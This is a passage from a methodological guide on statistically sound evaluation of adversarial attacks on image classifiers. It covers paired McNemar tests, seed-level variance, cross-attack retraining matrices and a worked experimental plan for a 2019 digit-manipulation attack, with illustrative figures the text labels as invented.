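When two attacks face the same classifier and the same images, each image gives a pair of results. Shirian and colleagues used this in a test on 700 ImageNet photographs, after five runs of APGD with a cap of 64/255 and five without:

| | Uncapped attack succeeded | Uncapped attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Capped attack succeeded** | 643 | 18 |
| **Capped attack failed** | 4 | 35 |

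The success rate is 94.4% with the cap (95% interval 92.5% to 95.9%) and 92.4% without it (90.2% to 94.2%). The intervals overlap, and a test that treated the two sets of results as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.13.

McNemar's test uses only the 22 images on which the attacks had different results. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would have a probability of 0.0043. The 678 images with matching results don't help show which attack is stronger, but they make the unpaired test less sensitive.

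One can put an interval around the difference in success rates by drawing images at random with replacement, keeping each image's two results together, and recomputing the difference. Shirian and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times.

### Treat training runs as the independent samples

The McNemar result applies to one trained ResNet-50. Shirian and colleagues varied the random seeds of the attack but didn't retrain the network, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between training runs. That variation matters for the manipulations because the 2019 CNN's scores on clean digits differed a lot between experiments.

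Suppose a researcher trains five CNNs and, for each one, subtracts the success rate of the game manipulation from that of a query-only attack. In this invented example, the differences are 5, 1, 8, −2 and 3 percentage points. Their mean is 3, with a standard 95% interval of −1.7 to 7.7. Five networks are too few here to show which attack is stronger on average.

Suppose the researcher also tries four mutation steps on each network and gets the same difference every time. The extra 15 numbers contain no information about how another network would behave, so treating all 20 as independent wrongly narrows the interval to between 1.4 and 4.6. The t-tests across search settings in both game papers have this problem. Results for different settings should be averaged within each network, or plotted to show how sensitive the attack is to them.

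Digit pairs also overlap if they share a digit. The ten digits can be split into five pairs with no digit in common, such as 7–9, 1–4, 2–6, 3–8 and 0–5. These pairs may still not be fully independent, but a weakness in recognising 8s can affect only one of them.

### Let the defender retrain, then test everything against everything

Once the results on frozen classifiers are complete, the defender retrains a copy of the CNN against each attack. Every copy should start from the same weights and train for the same number of epochs on the same number of clean and altered images. If the attacker searches again after each retraining, every attack should get the same number of rounds. During retraining, the defender should add the perturbation to some images of both digits, so that the perturbation doesn't reveal the label.

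One more copy trains for equally long on clean images only. Every attack then runs again on every classifier. The results form a matrix like this one, which gives invented error rates on 1,000 test 7s at one size limit:

| Classifier retrained on | No attack | Game manipulation | Shared gradient | Query-only | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original CNN) | 1% | 25% | 42% | 28% | 7% |
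| Clean images | 1% | 23% | 40% | 26% | 6% |
| Game manipulation | 2% | 18% | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| Shared gradient | 2% | 11% | 20% | 13% | 4% |
| Query-only | 2% | 19% | 38% | 17% | 5% |
| Noise | 1% | 22% | 39% | 25% | 3% |

Each row of the table is one classifier, and each column is one attack. For a defender who doesn't know which attack will come, the highest error in a row matters most. Here it is 39% after retraining on the game manipulation and 20% after retraining on the shared gradient attack. The comparison also needs the same table for the 9s, because a classifier that called every image a 7 would have no errors on 7s.

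The diagonal holds the results for classifiers tested on the kind of attack they trained on. These results can look much better if the test reuses the old perturbation instead of searching for a new one. Suppose retraining on the game manipulation cuts the error on 7s carrying the original α from 25% to 2%, but a new annealing search raises it to 18% and a gradient search raises it to 39%. A paper that reported only the drop to 2% would seem to have solved the problem. Both game papers report results from tests that reuse the old perturbation. Chivukula and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on other attacks, but only against their own manipulations, which fills in a single column.

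Adding the original α to the 9s would also show whether the retrained classifier has learned to treat α as a sign of the digit 7.

Off-diagonal results can also be too optimistic if the attacks resemble each other. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trains each detector of attacked images on one of eight attacks and tests it on the others. A detector trained on FGSM had an average F1 of 99.25% on other gradient-based attacks such as PGD, but only 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper describes as a physical attack. The paper tests detectors rather than retrained classifiers, but the design problem is the same. A matrix containing only FGSM, PGD and their variants would reveal little about a game-theoretic attack.

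A classifier retrained on all the attacks together can have its own row, but that row doesn't test unfamiliar attacks. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which also concerns detectors, avoids the term "attack-agnostic" for this kind of training. It tests unfamiliar attacks separately by training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, then the reverse. For retrained classifiers, one could leave a different attack out of training each time and test on it.

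Results for perturbations computed on another network should go in a separate matrix. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained models had an accuracy of 48.09% against perturbations computed on ordinary models, but did much worse against perturbations computed on other adversarially trained models. A transfer test of a retrained classifier should therefore include perturbations computed on other retrained classifiers as well as on the original CNN.

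With six classifiers, four attacks and five training seeds, the matrix takes 120 searches per digit pair. Each search takes 3.3 million passes, so the total is about 400 million. Using the genetic search for the game manipulation would add nearly 11 billion passes, so it makes sense to use the annealing version for the full matrix and test the genetic one on fewer classifiers.

### A plan for the 2019 manipulation

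The plan compares the annealing attack with a shared gradient attack, a query-only attack and random noise. The data set has 7,293 images of the digit 7 and 6,958 of the digit 9.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | With equal passes, does the annealing search find a more harmful shared perturbation than the other searches? |
| Digits | 7s that should pass as 9s, then the four other separate pairs |
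| Images | 1,000 of each digit for testing, 293 for tuning, and the remaining 6,000 7s and 5,665 9s for training |
| Classifiers | A CNN trained on real digits and the same CNN trained on DCGAN images, with five training seeds each |
| Access | Training images and labels for every attack; weights for the gradient attack and only recall for the others |
| Perturbation | One for all 7s, within the annealing search's permitted region; 9s unchanged |
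| Size | l2 norm of x' − x on grey images with values from 0 to 1; limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 |
| Budget | 550 passes per training 7 for each attack and limit |
| Tuning | Ten settings per attack, tried on a separate CNN and then frozen |
| Label check | People identify 100 altered test images per attack and limit, mixed with unaltered ones |
| Statistics | McNemar's test for each classifier, and an interval over the five training seeds |

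The annealing attack starts with λ = 10 and with 50 candidates at each of 11 temperatures. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the starting and final temperatures are divided by 255, to about 3.9 and 0.02. Without this scaling, the search would accept almost every candidate.

The shared gradient attack goes through the training 7s 275 times, with one forward and one backward pass per image, to maximise the average loss. The query-only attack tests 550 candidate changes to square regions of one shared perturbation and keeps each change that lowers recall. The noise control draws 550 random patterns at the full size limit and keeps the one with the lowest recall on the training images. The average result for all 550 patterns shows the effect of noise without selection.

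All four attacks run directly on each classifier. The perturbations computed on the real-data CNN are also tried on the GAN-trained classifier, as in the 2019 paper. The following table uses invented figures to show how the results might look at a size limit of 1.5, averaged over the five seeds. Apart from the clean error, the figures are success rates on test 7s that the classifier got right before the attack.

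| | CNN | GAN-trained, attacked directly | GAN-trained, attack from the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without an attack | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Game manipulation | 24% | 31% | 15% |
| Shared gradient | 41% | 52% | 29% |
| Query-only | 27% | 33% | 17% |
| Best of 550 noise patterns | 6% | 9% | 7% |

On the CNN, the game manipulation succeeds four times as often as the best noise pattern, so its search does use recall. The gradient attack is 17 points stronger, which is unsurprising because it has access to the network's weights. If it had done worse, the first step would be to check it for faults.

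The query-only attack has the same information as the game manipulation and leads by three points. Suppose that on one of the five CNNs, both attacks fool 180 of the 990 correctly classified 7s, only the game manipulation fools 58, and only the query-only attack fools 87. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the query-only attack is probably stronger on that network. But if its leads on the five networks are 5, 1, 8, −2 and 3 points, as in the earlier example, the confidence interval for the mean lead includes zero. The researcher could train more networks or report the comparison as undecided.

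The game manipulation succeeds on 24% of images against the CNN but only 15% when transferred to the GAN-trained classifier, so the GAN-trained classifier looks more robust. A new search against the GAN-trained classifier succeeds on 31%, which makes it look less robust than the CNN. Before concluding that GAN training makes a classifier more vulnerable, the researcher should repeat the comparison on the 7s that both classifiers got right and check the interval over the five seeds.
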